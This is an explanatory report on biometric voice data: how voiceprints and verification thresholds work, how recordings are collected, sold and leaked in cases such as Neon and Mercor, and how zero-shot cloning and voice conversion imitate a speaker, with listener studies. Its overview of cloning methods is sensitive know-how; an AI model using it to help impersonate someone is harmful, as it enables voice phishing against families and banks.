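# Misuse of biometric voice data: voice phishing, resale of recordings and identification from audio snippets

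## What a voice recording reveals about identity

Biometric voice data is recorded speech, or data computed from speech, that people or software can use to recognise the speaker. Online banks use it to check customers' voices automatically, and forensic practitioners present voice evidence in court (Bonastre, Delgado and colleagues, 2021, *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics*). Misuse begins when somebody uses a recording made for one purpose for another that the speaker never agreed to.

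Suppose Anna has a five-second voicemail greeting that does not give her name. A stranger who reaches it can record it and sell the recording. The stranger can also use the recording and voice-cloning software to generate new speech that sounds like Anna, then play it to her father or her bank. Or the stranger can find out whose voice it is by comparing the greeting with recordings that have names attached. Cloning and recognition both work because Anna's voice differs from other people's in ways that software can measure.

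### What makes a voice distinctive

Speech starts at the vocal folds, two bands of tissue in the larynx whose rate of vibration sets the pitch. The vocal tract above them, made up of the throat, mouth and nose, filters the sound and strengthens some frequencies, called formants. In *Speaker effects in language comprehension*, Wu and Cai (2026) attribute the largest differences between voices mainly to this anatomy. Men's vocal folds are typically longer and thicker than women's, so they vibrate more slowly and produce a lower pitch. Men also typically have longer vocal tracts, which lower the formants.

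Finer differences in anatomy are also audible. Moran, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Interindividual vocal tract diversity influences the phonetic diversification of spoken languages*, analysed MRI films of 32 American English speakers pronouncing five vowels, and marked 95 anatomical landmarks on each image. The vocal tract shapes used for a given vowel varied a great deal from person to person, but the resulting sounds varied much less because speakers partly compensated for their anatomy. Speakers with short, rounded palates still differed systematically from those with long, shallow ones, both in timbre and in how far apart their vowels lay, independently of sex and vocal tract size.

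A voice reflects habits as well as anatomy, including accent, rhythm and the way a person runs words together. Wu and Cai stress that some differences that sound physical are partly learned, including some of the pitch difference between men and women. Researchers have long looked for a short list of acoustic features that would identify any speaker, but according to *Familiarity and Voice Representation*, no study had described one that works for every voice.

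### From speech to voiceprint

Modern software makes up for the missing list by learning from examples. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (Li, Cheng and Li, 2025) describes a system with a typical overall design. It cuts speech into overlapping frames 25 milliseconds long, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy of each frame in 80 frequency bands. A large neural network, already trained on 4.5 million hours of speech in 143 languages, turns these measurements into a richer description of each frame. A pooling step then combines the frames, giving some more weight than others, and a final step reduces the result to 256 numbers, however long the recording is.

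A voiceprint, which engineers call a speaker embedding, is a list of numbers computed from speech. A neural network is trained to place voiceprints of the same person close together and those of different people far apart. *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one common training scheme. The software averages the voiceprints from several of a speaker's recordings into a reference point and holds one recording back. Training then adjusts the network until the held-back recording's voiceprint is nearer to its own speaker's reference point than to anyone else's.

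The network keeps information that helps tell people apart and may discard the rest. In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) tried to predict measured features of speech from seven kinds of voiceprint. They could predict average pitch and timbre well, but mostly not speaking rate, the length of vowel-like sounds or variations in loudness. A voiceprint therefore reveals more about a person's vocal tract than about how they talk.

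Losing a recording therefore has different consequences from losing a voiceprint. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "biometric sample" for the representation that exists before software extracts features. Anna's greeting is such a sample, containing her words, her accent and the acoustics of her hallway. Whoever holds it can use it to clone her voice or analyse it with future software. Her voiceprint is a few hundred numbers, useful mainly for comparing with other voiceprints from the same software, because systems differ in what their numbers mean and in their range of scores.

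### Scores, thresholds and errors

The standard way to compare two voiceprints is cosine similarity, which treats each list of numbers as an arrow and measures the angle between the arrows. For voiceprints a and b with n numbers each:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

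This example uses invented voiceprints of three numbers each. Suppose Anna's stored voiceprint is (2, 1, 2) and a new call from her gives (2, 2, 1). The top line of the formula is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, and each arrow has length 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. If a stranger's call gives (2, −2, 1), the top line is 4 − 2 + 2 = 4 and the arrow's length is again 3, so the similarity is 4/9, or about 0.44. With a threshold of 0.60, the bank's software accepts Anna and rejects the stranger.

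Real scores are rarely so clean. Say Anna calls five times and scores 0.89, 0.84, 0.78, 0.70 and, with a cold and a poor line, 0.55. Five other people try to pass as her. Her sister scores 0.62, and the others 0.44, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.08. No threshold sorts all ten calls correctly:

| Threshold | Other people wrongly accepted | Anna wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
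| 0.60 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.65 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

The middle column gives the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly accepts as the same person. The right-hand column gives the false rejection rate, the share of comparisons between recordings of one person that the system wrongly rejects. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where these two rates are equal. In this example it is 20%, at a threshold of 0.60. Researchers like the EER because it is a single number, but it does not reflect the threshold an operator has set, and Bonastre and colleagues acknowledge that international standards now advise against it.

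Most published figures come from VoxCeleb, a collection of speech from celebrities' YouTube videos. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) lists EERs on its standard test of 8.8% for an early statistical method and 0.8% for a later neural network called ECAPA-TDNN. Li and colleagues reached 0.12%. Error rates are higher on harder material. A version of Li and colleagues' system trained only on Chinese data had an EER of 4.67% on CN-Celeb, a Chinese collection. In *VoxAging*, Ai, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested a model with an EER of 0.57% on VoxCeleb and measured 2.89% on their English online videos and 10.52% on their Mandarin ones. A vendor's benchmark figure is best read as the lowest error rate to expect in real use.

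NIST's July 2025 authentication guideline requires biometric systems to have a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better, and it prohibits voice comparison.

A similarity score of 0.89 does not mean that two voices sound 89% alike. Chen and colleagues trained models under 35 different conditions and compared their similarity scores with listeners' ratings of how alike pairs of different speakers sounded. The models with the lowest EER were no better at matching the listeners' ratings; the correlation was practically zero (0.07). So a voice can pass a bank's software check without convincing Anna's father, or convince him without passing the check.

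### Checking a voice, finding a voice, describing a voice

Anna's bank uses speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. The stranger with the nameless greeting needs speaker identification, which searches a set of known voices for the person who is speaking. *HyVox* (2026), a design for low-power devices, identifies speakers by averaging each known speaker's voiceprints into one reference, finding the reference with the highest cosine similarity to the new recording, and rejecting the match if the similarity falls below a threshold.

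Identifying a speaker from a set of people uses almost the same calculation as verification, but each person added to the set increases the risk of a false match. With a false match rate of 1%, a search through 10,000 strangers would produce about 100 false matches. With a rate of one in 10,000, it would still produce about one.

This is also why it is hard to say whether a voice is "unique". Aalto University's textbook chapter *Security and privacy in speech technology* gives the example of a single "Hello". Your partner recognises yours on the phone at once, but would probably fail to pick it out of 10,000 others. Vestman, Kinnunen and colleagues (2019), in *Voice Mimicry Attacks Assisted by Automatic Speaker Verification*, consider the word misleading for any biometric, because the systems produce probabilities, never exact matches. A search can also do harm without identifying one person,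 as in the Aalto chapter's example of a result that narrows the speaker down to you or one of your parents.

Identity is also different from attributes, which are facts about a speaker, such as age, accent or health, that software can estimate from a voice without knowing who is talking. In practice, the same numbers computed from a voice can often be used to determine both. *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2025) found that a speaker's gender could be predicted almost perfectly from voiceprints designed only for recognition. In *VoxKnesset*, Marmor, Zulti and colleagues (2026) applied a general-purpose speech model to recordings of Israeli members of parliament and could identify gender with 99.9% accuracy and estimate age with an average error of 6.3 years. Removing Anna's name from a file therefore still leaves a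 good deal of information about her in it. Speaker anonymisation goes further by changing a recording so that the words remain but the voice can no longer be linked to the speaker.

### Why a leaked voice is not like a leaked password

Someone whose password leaks can choose a new one, which makes the old one useless. A voice "cannot easily be changed", according to EPFL's *What your voice gives away* (2026). People do retrain their voices, and Wu and Cai mention transgender women who raise their pitch and adjust their resonance. But companies could not reasonably ask customers to do that after every data breach, and retraining would not change the palate or the nasal cavity.

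A password also works only while it is secret, but a voice was never secret. Anna uses hers in shops, in meetings and in every video she posts. Vestman and colleagues point out that very few people would knowingly put a credit card number on a public website, but hardly anyone seems to worry about uploading their voice and face. Even a bank that protects its own recordings perfectly cannot control the recordings its customers have published themselves.

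Old recordings remain useful for identifying speakers. Marmor and colleagues compared speeches by the same politicians recorded up to 15 years apart. The strongest model's equal error rate more than doubled, from 2.15% to 4.58%, but it still got about 95 comparisons in 100 right with 15-year-old recordings.

Existing recordings become easier to identify as speaker recognition software improves. The error rate on VoxCeleb, a fixed set of celebrity clips, fell from 8.8% to 0.12%, so the speakers became far easier to recognise even though their recordings had not changed. Vestman and colleagues warned in 2019 that material nobody could search then might later become searchable, for example through a service that links an embarrassing anonymous video to a named social media profile. Aalto University also points to unknown people who later become famous. It concludes that datasets which were once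 adequately protected become exposed over time, and recommends giving them an expiry date.

### How much a voice changes

An old recording identifies a speaker less reliably than a recent one. Ai and colleagues followed speakers through weekly online videos for up to 17 years. The average similarity to the first recordings fell below a threshold of 0.5 after about ten years in a sample of ten English speakers, and after about eight years in a sample of ten Mandarin speakers. Over ten years, the equal error rate (EER) in the English group rose more for women (from 4.15% to 6.77%) than for men (from 3.54% to 4.09%). Some of this change may come from different microphones and rooms rather than ageing. Marmor and colleagues say they could not separate the effects of ageing from those of recording conditions in their parliamentary recordings.

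Sound quality alone can greatly affect whether software recognizes a voice. Carbonneau and colleagues added white noise to recordings and tested whether speaker recognition software still treated the clean and noisy copies as one voice. With a little noise, it mostly did. When the noise was as loud as the speech, all seven systems separated the copies almost as reliably as if they had come from two people. One older system failed just as badly after a simple change in treble and bass that does not alter whose voice a listener hears.

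Illness should have a similar effect, though probably a smaller one. The voiceprints in that study encoded how much noise a voice contains relative to its clear tone, and hoarseness changes that ratio. Her bank's voice check may well reject Anna when she has laryngitis but accept a clean recording of her from years earlier.

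## How voice recordings are collected, sold and leaked

Developers of speech software need large amounts of natural speech, and companies openly collect it and sell it to them. A recording often passes through several companies. The first records the speaker under terms the speaker may not have read, then gives a copy to a buyer or partner with a licence to use it in certain ways. The speaker usually deals only with the first company and rarely learns what the others do with the recording.

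### Neon: selling phone calls by the minute

Neon, a phone app that launched in the United States in September 2025, paid people to record their own calls and sold the recordings to AI companies. About a week after launch, it was among the top five free iPhone apps. According to Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025), users earned 15 cents a minute ($9 an hour) if the other person did not have the app and 30 cents a minute ($18 an hour) if both did, up to $30 a day. AI companies presumably paid Neon more than that, since Neon depended on the difference for its income.

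In return, users gave Neon what CyberInsider describes as a global, irrevocable and sublicensable licence to store, modify, reproduce and distribute their recordings. Users could not withdraw this permission, and Neon could pass its rights on to buyers they had never heard of. Neon would let users opt out of new uses of their data, but they had to keep watching for changes to the policy.

Neon also promised never to sell users' "personal data" and said it anonymised recordings before selling them. Both statements can be true only if a voice recording without a name attached does not count as personal data, even though software can still recognise the speaker.

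The person on the other end of the call had less say. When someone called through the app, Neon promised to record only the caller's side unless the other person also used Neon, in which case it recorded both. Recipients who did not use Neon earned nothing. Malwarebytes doubted that Neon could separate the two sides, although CyberInsider reports that the audio files later exposed contained only Neon users' voices. According to TechRadar's *This viral app paid users to sell their private phone calls*, the app apparently did not tell anyone on a call that it was recording.

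Neon's per-minute payments also gave users a reason to cheat. The technology news site TechCrunch found long calls in which users seemed to be secretly recording conversations with people around them, who had not consented and were not paid. Neon could also still record people who had deleted the app without closing their accounts, whenever another Neon user called them.

TechCrunch's reporters then found a security flaw by making test calls and watching the data pass between the app and Neon's servers. The servers checked that a user was logged in, but not that the calls requested were that user's own. Any user could obtain other people's transcripts, links to their audio, the phone numbers of both parties, and the time and length of each call. Anyone with an audio link could download the recording. The phone numbers made it possible to link supposedly anonymous voice recordings to the people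 speaking.

Neon's founder, Alex Kiam, took the servers down after TechCrunch alerted him. He emailed users that he was adding "extra layers of security" but did not mention the exposed calls. He told Business Insider that a security audit could take one to two weeks, according to Particle.news' *Viral Call-Recording App Neon Goes Offline After Security Flaw Exposes Users' Data*. TechRadar found no indication of when or whether the app would return. The reporters had shown that any user could take other people's recordings, but not that anyone else had done so.

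### Voice actors and what their contracts cover

Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025), in *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, interviewed 20 professional voice actors for about an hour each. The actors, who had between 4 and 20 years of experience, described losing control at every stage of a job, even though they negotiate contracts and some have agents, which should give them more control than Neon's users have.

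The voice actors in the study considered the audition one of the riskiest stages. An actor sends a sample to a client, who on some platforms can stay anonymous, and usually no contract limits what the client does with it. One actor's client used the audition recording as the finished job and booked the actor only later. Several others suspected that clients had misused their auditions but could not trace the files. One actor treats a request for an unusually long sample as a warning sign, since an audiobook audition should not need more than 60 seconds. Some actors knew that colleagues inserted beeps to make a sample unusable for other purposes, but most rejected the idea because they might lose the job.

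If the actor gets the part, the contract sets out what the client may do with the recordings. Clients pay by the session, for use over a fixed period, or for use forever (a "perpetual buyout"). One participant recorded the original male voice of a large technology company's voice assistant. He received a fee for a single session and a yearly payment for not working for competitors. His contract covered use "in any form or technology now known or unknown, in perpetuity". He learned from his daughter and a friend that the company was renting his voice to other businesses. It appeared in explainer videos, commercials and a video game, and he received no extra pay. He has since negotiated a higher rate, but he still earns far less than the actor who recorded the assistant's female voice, who reportedly gets about $250,000 a year.

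The company went far beyond what this actor had expected, though his contract may have allowed it. Other participants described clearer breaches. A game developer synthesised one actor's voice despite a "No-AI" clause, which the people building the game had never seen. In another case, a publisher signed an attachment that permitted replication of a narrator's voice, and the narrator never saw it. One actor said that performers sign away "the right to the performance and not the voice print". A contract can make that distinction, but a recording of the performance also contains the voice.

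After delivering a recording, actors mostly depend on luck to discover misuse. One told the researchers there was "no way to verify that a client sticks to their usage agreement" except by coming across the result. Another happened to hear a political commercial in which a voice that sounded like hers read words she had never recorded. A third found a TikTok video in which someone had used a voice sample from her website and added words she had never said with AI. Actors also worried about "pick-ups", small corrections that clients once paid them to come back and record. Some clients now use an AI imitation instead.

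These interviews with 20 volunteers show how recordings are reused, but not how often. The researchers did not check the actors' accounts against contracts or audio. Sharma and colleagues list 16 incidents, but several entries repeat the same case, and the actors had only feared, not experienced, the scam calls with a relative's cloned voice. Many participants now attach a standard AI clause from the National Association of Voice Actors to their contracts. The clause gives them a claim against the client who signed it, but helps little against a stranger who obtains the file. Some voice actors have gone to court instead.

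### Recordings that nobody sold

Many people supply voice data without taking part in any sale. Callers to the financial company John Hancock, for example, reached a call centre that ran on Amazon's services and used biometric software from a third company, Pindrop. Biometric Update's *Judge allows voice biometrics data privacy lawsuit against Amazon to add plaintiffs* describes a suit over whether Amazon had obtained the callers' informed consent before collecting their voice biometrics. A customer who calls one company may therefore be giving her voice to three, and she would learn little about this from the usual announcement that calls are recorded for quality purposes.

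When one participant in an online meeting switches on notetaking software, everyone else's voice is also recorded and sent to the company that runs it. *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits*, by the lawyer Jennifer Ruehr, discusses a case accusing Otter.ai of training its transcription tool on users' conversations. A more recent complaint alleges that Granola's notetaker joined video calls without the participants' knowledge. In August 2026, plaintiffs alleged that Apple, Meta and seven other technology companies had collected users' recordings without consent to train AI, according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026).

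Developers can also copy speech that people have published. Engineers test speaker recognition on VoxCeleb, for example, which contains speech from videos that celebrities made for other purposes. Sharma and colleagues mention a YouTube creator who sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had transcribed millions of hours of video without the creators' consent.

LibriSpeech is a more difficult case. Researchers built this widely used dataset from audiobooks that volunteers read for LibriVox, a free library. Sharma and colleagues object that companies have since used such contributions commercially, often without consent or credit. But LibriVox volunteers release their readings into the public domain, which allows anyone to use them for anything. The objection is mainly that nobody could have known, when agreeing to those terms, that a reading of a novel would one day be enough to copy the reader's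 voice.

### Recordings left open to anyone

A company can expose recordings simply by storing them where anyone can open them. In 2025 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found about 1.6 million recorded phone calls and voicemails from gym customers in a database without a password. The database belonged to Hello Gym, a contractor that provides phone and sales services to gyms. In many of the calls, customers gave their names and phone numbers and explained why they were calling. Hello Gym closed the database after Fowler reported it. He could not tell whether anyone else had found it first.

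A larger collection came to light in March 2026. Researchers at the news site Cybernews found more than 46 million files, nearly 10 terabytes, in an open cloud storage account linked to Abceed, a Japanese app for learning English with around 5 million users. MyBusiness.com's *Millions of leaked voice recordings raise new AI fraud risks* (2026) reports that most of the files were recordings of users practising spoken English. Access was restricted after Cybernews notified the company.

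Those totals work out to a little over 200 kilobytes per file and about nine files per user. A file that size can hold between about seven seconds and half a minute of speech, depending on the audio format. Nine files would give anyone trying to clone a user's voice several samples. Learners' recordings are likely to be useful for cloning because a learner generally speaks alone and close to the microphone.

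Fowler and Cybernews each showed that recordings in both collections were exposed to outsiders by opening them themselves. Neither showed that a criminal had copied the recordings. Storage logs might settle that question, but the companies hold them.

### What the thieves took from Mercor

The theft of data from Mercor is proven, but how much of that data was speech is much less certain. Mercor is a San Francisco company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Applicants do recorded video interviews with an AI system and prove their identity with documents such as passports.

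In March 2026, attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI services. The code stole login credentials from companies that installed it. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. An extortion gang called Lapsus$ then claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's files. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, relays the gang's breakdown, to which the last column here adds whether each part would contain speech:

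| Part of the claimed haul | Size | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Video interviews and identity documents | 3 TB | In the interviews |
| Source code | 939 GB | None |
| User database | 211 GB | Probably none |

Even by the gang's own account, more than a quarter of the data was code and user records. The rest was a mix of interview videos and passport scans. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) gives a rough figure of 1,000 hours of video per terabyte. Three terabytes would hold about 3,000 hours if they contained only video, and most of the data in each file would be images rather than sound.

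The best evidence that the thieves took any speech comes from the samples of stolen data that Lapsus$ published. Nolan reports that they included two videos that seemed to show contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. The lawsuits add less evidence than they appear to. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the law firms suing the company, repeats almost the same data sizes, but the firm's complaint took them from public reporting. The size the gang claimed also varied, since The Record reported it as "hundreds of gigabytes".

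Oravys, a company that sells software for detecting fake voices, gives a far more alarming account in its blog post *4TB of voice samples were just stolen from 40,000 AI contractors*, which ends by offering Mercor's contractors a free check. The headline describes all 4TB as voice samples, which contradicts both the breakdown above and the post's own figures. Oravys says the recordings run two to five minutes per contractor. Uncompressed CD-quality sound in one channel takes about 5.3 megabytes a minute, so five minutes from each of 40,000 people would come to about one terabyte. The post also cites a total for fraud losses in the whole of 2026, though the year has not ended.

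Oravys attributes the number 40,000 to an index of the leaked files, but does not link to that index. In a lawsuit filed on 1 April, Hawaii resident Lisa Gill also alleges that the attack exposed the personal data of more than 40,000 people, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. Her figure estimates how many people a suit might cover and does not count voices. Plaintiffs in other early suits put the number only at more than 100, HR Dive reported.

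Mercor (2026) reported a smaller loss, announcing in June 2026 that the breach had affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts and that it had no evidence of fraudulent use. The company did not mention voice recordings. It wrote to each affected person listing the kinds of data taken, but the list is blank in the copy of the letter that Massachusetts published. Both companies have an obvious interest in the size of the reported loss, Mercor in a small number and Oravys in a large one. The thieves probably took some interview recordings, but the public evidence does not show how many.

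Contractors began suing the day after Mercor confirmed the breach. By 23 April they had filed at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. Most of the early complaints accuse Mercor of careless security. Gill alleges that it did not encrypt sensitive data or require a second login step. ComplianceHub.Wiki reports that the plaintiffs in a Texas suit, Heidi White and Kristen Beltran, accuse Mercor of selling or licensing recorded interviews to unnamed AI companies for training. If that is true, Mercor had already supplied some contractors' voices to other companies before the breach.

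Mercor denies the allegations and calls them speculative, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. The suits appear to be still pending, and no ruling on liability has been reported. Many contractors may never be heard in court, because Mercor's worker agreement requires private arbitration of disputes. ClaimsHero, a company that recruits claimants, is organising many individual arbitration claims instead.

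### Is there a criminal market for voices?

The evidence that criminals trade in voice samples is thin. The most direct example is again Mercor. ClaimDepot's *Mercor Data Breach* (2026) reports that Lapsus$ announced on Telegram on 30 March 2026 that it was selling the company's data, and ComplianceHub.Wiki reports that the gang also began an auction on criminal forums. But the Telegram post advertised databases, source code, and customer and employee data, so any voice recordings would have been part of that bundle. No buyer or price is on public record, and an extortion gang may announce a sale mainly to frighten the victim into paying.

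The legal trade in voice recordings is much better documented than the black market. Neon published its rates and licence terms, and voice actors have described contracts under which companies rented out their voices. People worried about where their recordings might end up therefore have firmer grounds for concern about the terms they accept than about illegal sales.

There is also reason to expect little demand for voice samples alone, because a fraudster who wants Anna's voice can take it from her videos for free. A stolen recording is worth paying for mainly when it comes with something the videos lack, such as a phone number, an account or a passport scan. Oravys makes this argument about Mercor, and it holds even if the company's figures are flawed. It would also mean that voice recordings are traded in larger packages of identity data, where nobody lists them separately.

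The lack of known sales is weak evidence that none take place. Sellers on closed forums avoid attention, and a victim who hears a cloned voice on the phone cannot tell whether the caller bought the original recording, stole it or found it online.

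## How a short sample becomes a cloned voice, and whether listeners notice

Software can clone Anna's voice from her five-second greeting in two ways. In text-to-speech cloning, someone types a sentence and the software generates both the voice and the delivery. In voice conversion, someone says the sentence aloud and the software changes the voice to Anna's but keeps the speaker's delivery.

### Typing words for a copied voice to speak

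Developers first train a text-to-speech system on a very large collection of other people's speech. The system can then produce fluent speech, so it needs Anna's greeting only for what is particular to her voice. Engineers call this zero-shot cloning because the training recordings contained no examples of her voice. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) introduced Microsoft's VALL-E, and many later systems follow its general design.

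VALL-E first uses an audio codec, software that compresses sound, to cut the sample into very short slices and describe each slice with a few whole numbers, called acoustic tokens. Other software turns text into a sequence of symbols. In *VALL-E 2* (2024), this text is a transcript of the sample followed directly by the sentence the clone will speak.

A language model, the kind of software chatbots use to predict the next word, then predicts more acoustic tokens. It is given the whole text but has tokens only for the beginning, which Anna spoke. In the training recordings, the same voice usually continued to the end of the text, so the model continues in Anna's voice. VALL-E 2 predicts the first token of each slice in order and uses another model to predict the rest of the slice's tokens. The predicted tokens are numbers that describe a sentence Anna never said, and the codec's decoder turns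 them into a sound wave.

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes another kind of system, in which an encoder reduces the sample to a compact representation of the voice, much like a voiceprint, and a decoder applies it to new text. In many such systems, the decoder produces a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the speech has at each frequency and moment. Software called a vocoder then generates the sound wave from the spectrogram.

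Acoustic tokens keep most of the recording, including much that a voiceprint leaves out, so a clone built from them inherits more than one built from a voiceprint. VALL-E, which uses acoustic tokens, preserved the speaker's emotion and the acoustics of the room. A clone made this way from Anna's greeting might sound cheerful and echo like her hallway, which would suit a fake voicemail better than a fake emergency.

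A slower method is to train a model further on many recordings of one person. For *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), Gohsen, Libera and colleagues did this with at least an hour of speech from each of four television newsreaders.

### Changing one voice into another

*Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) defines voice conversion as making a recorded voice sound like another person's while keeping the meaning of what was said. It dates the technique to about 65 years before modern deepfakes.

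A typical modern system has two encoders. One extracts what the caller said and when, removing as much as possible of the caller's own voice. The other produces a description of Anna's voice from her sample. A decoder combines the two into a spectrogram or acoustic tokens, and the last stage turns these into sound, as in text-to-speech cloning. On a live call, the software has to process speech in short pieces and finish each one before the delay becomes noticeable.

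The conversion keeps the caller's pauses, speed and much of the intonation, so a fraudster can laugh, interrupt or answer an unexpected question without stopping to type. It also keeps the fraudster's habits, so a fast talker will still talk fast in Anna's voice. Anna's father might notice this, but a voiceprint comparison may miss it because voiceprints hold little information about speaking rate.

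### Where "three seconds" comes from

Many warnings about voice cloning say that three seconds of audio are enough. That figure appeared in the January 2023 experiments on VALL-E, a text-to-speech system. *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (2025) recounts that VALL-E could produce personalised speech from a three-second recording. In tests on the audiobook collection LibriSpeech and another set of read sentences, it reproduced voices better than the best earlier system. Its developers did not test whether a voice cloned from three seconds of audio would deceive the speaker's family.

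The popular claim that three seconds of audio is enough to clone a voice owes more to the security company McAfee, which announced in May 2023 that "in one instance" three seconds had produced an 85% match. International Business Times' *3 Seconds Of Audio Is All Generative AI Needs* quotes more careful wording from the underlying study, with "three to four seconds" of a researcher's voice and "an estimated 85%". A passage in McAfee's full report, *Beware the Artificial Impostor*, mentions only "a few seconds". A McAfee fact sheet for the United States omits these qualifications and states that it "only takes three seconds of audio to clone a person's voice".

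Others have since repeated the three-second and 85% figures as established results. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* presents the 85% match as an experimental finding. Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) attributes the three-second figure to its own researchers and describes it as progress since 2023, although McAfee published the same figure that year.

An estimated match for one voice does not show how many listeners would mistake the clone for the speaker. The three-second claim reasonably describes how little audio some systems will accept, but it does not establish how good the clone will be. The evidence on quality comes from listening experiments, nearly all of which used longer samples.

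### Does it sound like the same person?

A clone of Anna's voice can sound human without sounding like her, or it can sound like her but somewhat mechanical. Listeners in the Voice Conversion Challenge, a recurring research competition, therefore rate naturalness and speaker identity separately. Identity matters most for Anna's father, whereas a call-centre employee who has never met her can judge only whether the caller sounds human.

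In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) asked 304 listeners to judge whether two clips came from the same person. They used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 Americans, with two recorded responses from each. Each listener judged 40 pairs of clips, in which the voices said different things. The researchers did not mention that some voices might be synthetic. To make the task harder, they used voiceprints to pair each speaker with the most similar other speaker in the collection.

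Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, asked the same question on a larger scale, collecting 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners about 100 American public figures. Their clones came from a different commercial service, and each was based on a single interview or podcast excerpt averaging about 12 seconds. The two experiments produced these shares of "same person" answers:

| Pair of clips | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (average) |
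|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two similar people | 11% | 26% |

Tang and Groh's listeners judged a clone and its real speaker to be different people 41% of the time. They made the same judgment about two genuine recordings of the same speaker 31% of the time, so cloning added only about ten percentage points to an error that people already make with voices they do not know well.

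Recording conditions probably explain most of the difference between the two experiments. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded all their clips through the same web application, while Tang and Groh usually paired clips from separate interviews. When both clips came from one recording, Tang and Groh's listeners answered "same" 91% of the time. Tang and Groh also made each clone from a different interview than the clip it was compared with, so any difference between the two interviews could carry over to the clone. This resembles a fraud in which the victim remembers a voice from last Sunday and the scammer cloned it from an old video.

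Clones also vary in how convincing they are, so a fraudster who makes one clone of one person cannot count on the average result. In Barrington and colleagues' experiment, 27% of listeners accepted every clone as the real speaker, compared with 59% who accepted every genuine pair. In Tang and Groh's experiment, 26% of the clone pairs sounded like two different people to most listeners, compared with 17% of the genuine pairs from separate recordings.

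There seems to be no sharp point at which a voice starts to sound like a particular person. Tang and Groh blended pairs of cloned voices in different proportions and had listeners compare each blend with a real recording of one of the two speakers. When that speaker's voice made up at most a tenth of the blend, 24% of answers were "same". The share rose gradually, reaching 50% when the speaker's voice made up more than nine tenths.

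Tang and Groh compared the listeners' answers with similarity scores from eleven speech models. With all eleven models, listeners accepted high-scoring clones as the same person less often than genuine recordings with equal scores. A "match" percentage from software is therefore likely to overstate how convincing a clone sounds to people.

### Does it sound like a human being?

Barrington and colleagues played 300 other listeners two examples each of real and AI-generated voices, then asked them to judge whether the voices in single clips were real or AI-generated. They were right about 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, where guessing would give 50%. A fifth of them did no better than guessing on the clones. Clones made with this method usually passed for the right person, and they were also hard, though not impossible, to recognise as artificial.

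Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found even less difference between cloned and real voices. They cloned the voices of 40 speakers from about four minutes of speech each, and 50 British listeners judged the clones alongside real recordings. The listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. In a repeat with 50 new listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%. The first group showed no significant ability to tell the two apart, and the second showed very little.

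Those figures apply to cleaned-up recordings. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both the human and the synthetic clips, and regenerated clips with audible flaws. This treated both kinds of voice fairly, and a careful fraudster could also discard bad output. But it removed details that listeners might use, and nobody can clean up a live conversation in the same way.

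The experiment also included AI voices that did not copy anyone. Listeners judged only 41% of these to be human. They judged real voices to be human 81% of the time when the fakes were these voices, but only 62% of the time when the fakes were clones, even though the real recordings were identical, because the more convincing fakes made them doubt real voices.

Müller and Choong (2026) conclude in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* that people have become more suspicious of all recorded speech. They ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged real recordings and speech from 138 synthesis systems. Players recognised fakes almost as often as in a 2021 version of the game (71.2%, down from 72.9%), but they called real recordings fake 36% of the time, up from 27%. However, the players chose to take part, and some of the change may come from the different audio collections used in the two versions.

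Although the average for fakes was stable, detection differed widely between systems. Players caught 77% of the fakes from one family of newer systems but 61% of those from commercial services, which are the easiest for a fraudster to use. Practice with immediate feedback after each answer helped a little. Accuracy was 67% in players' first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15. A person who answers a suspicious phone call does not get such feedback in time.

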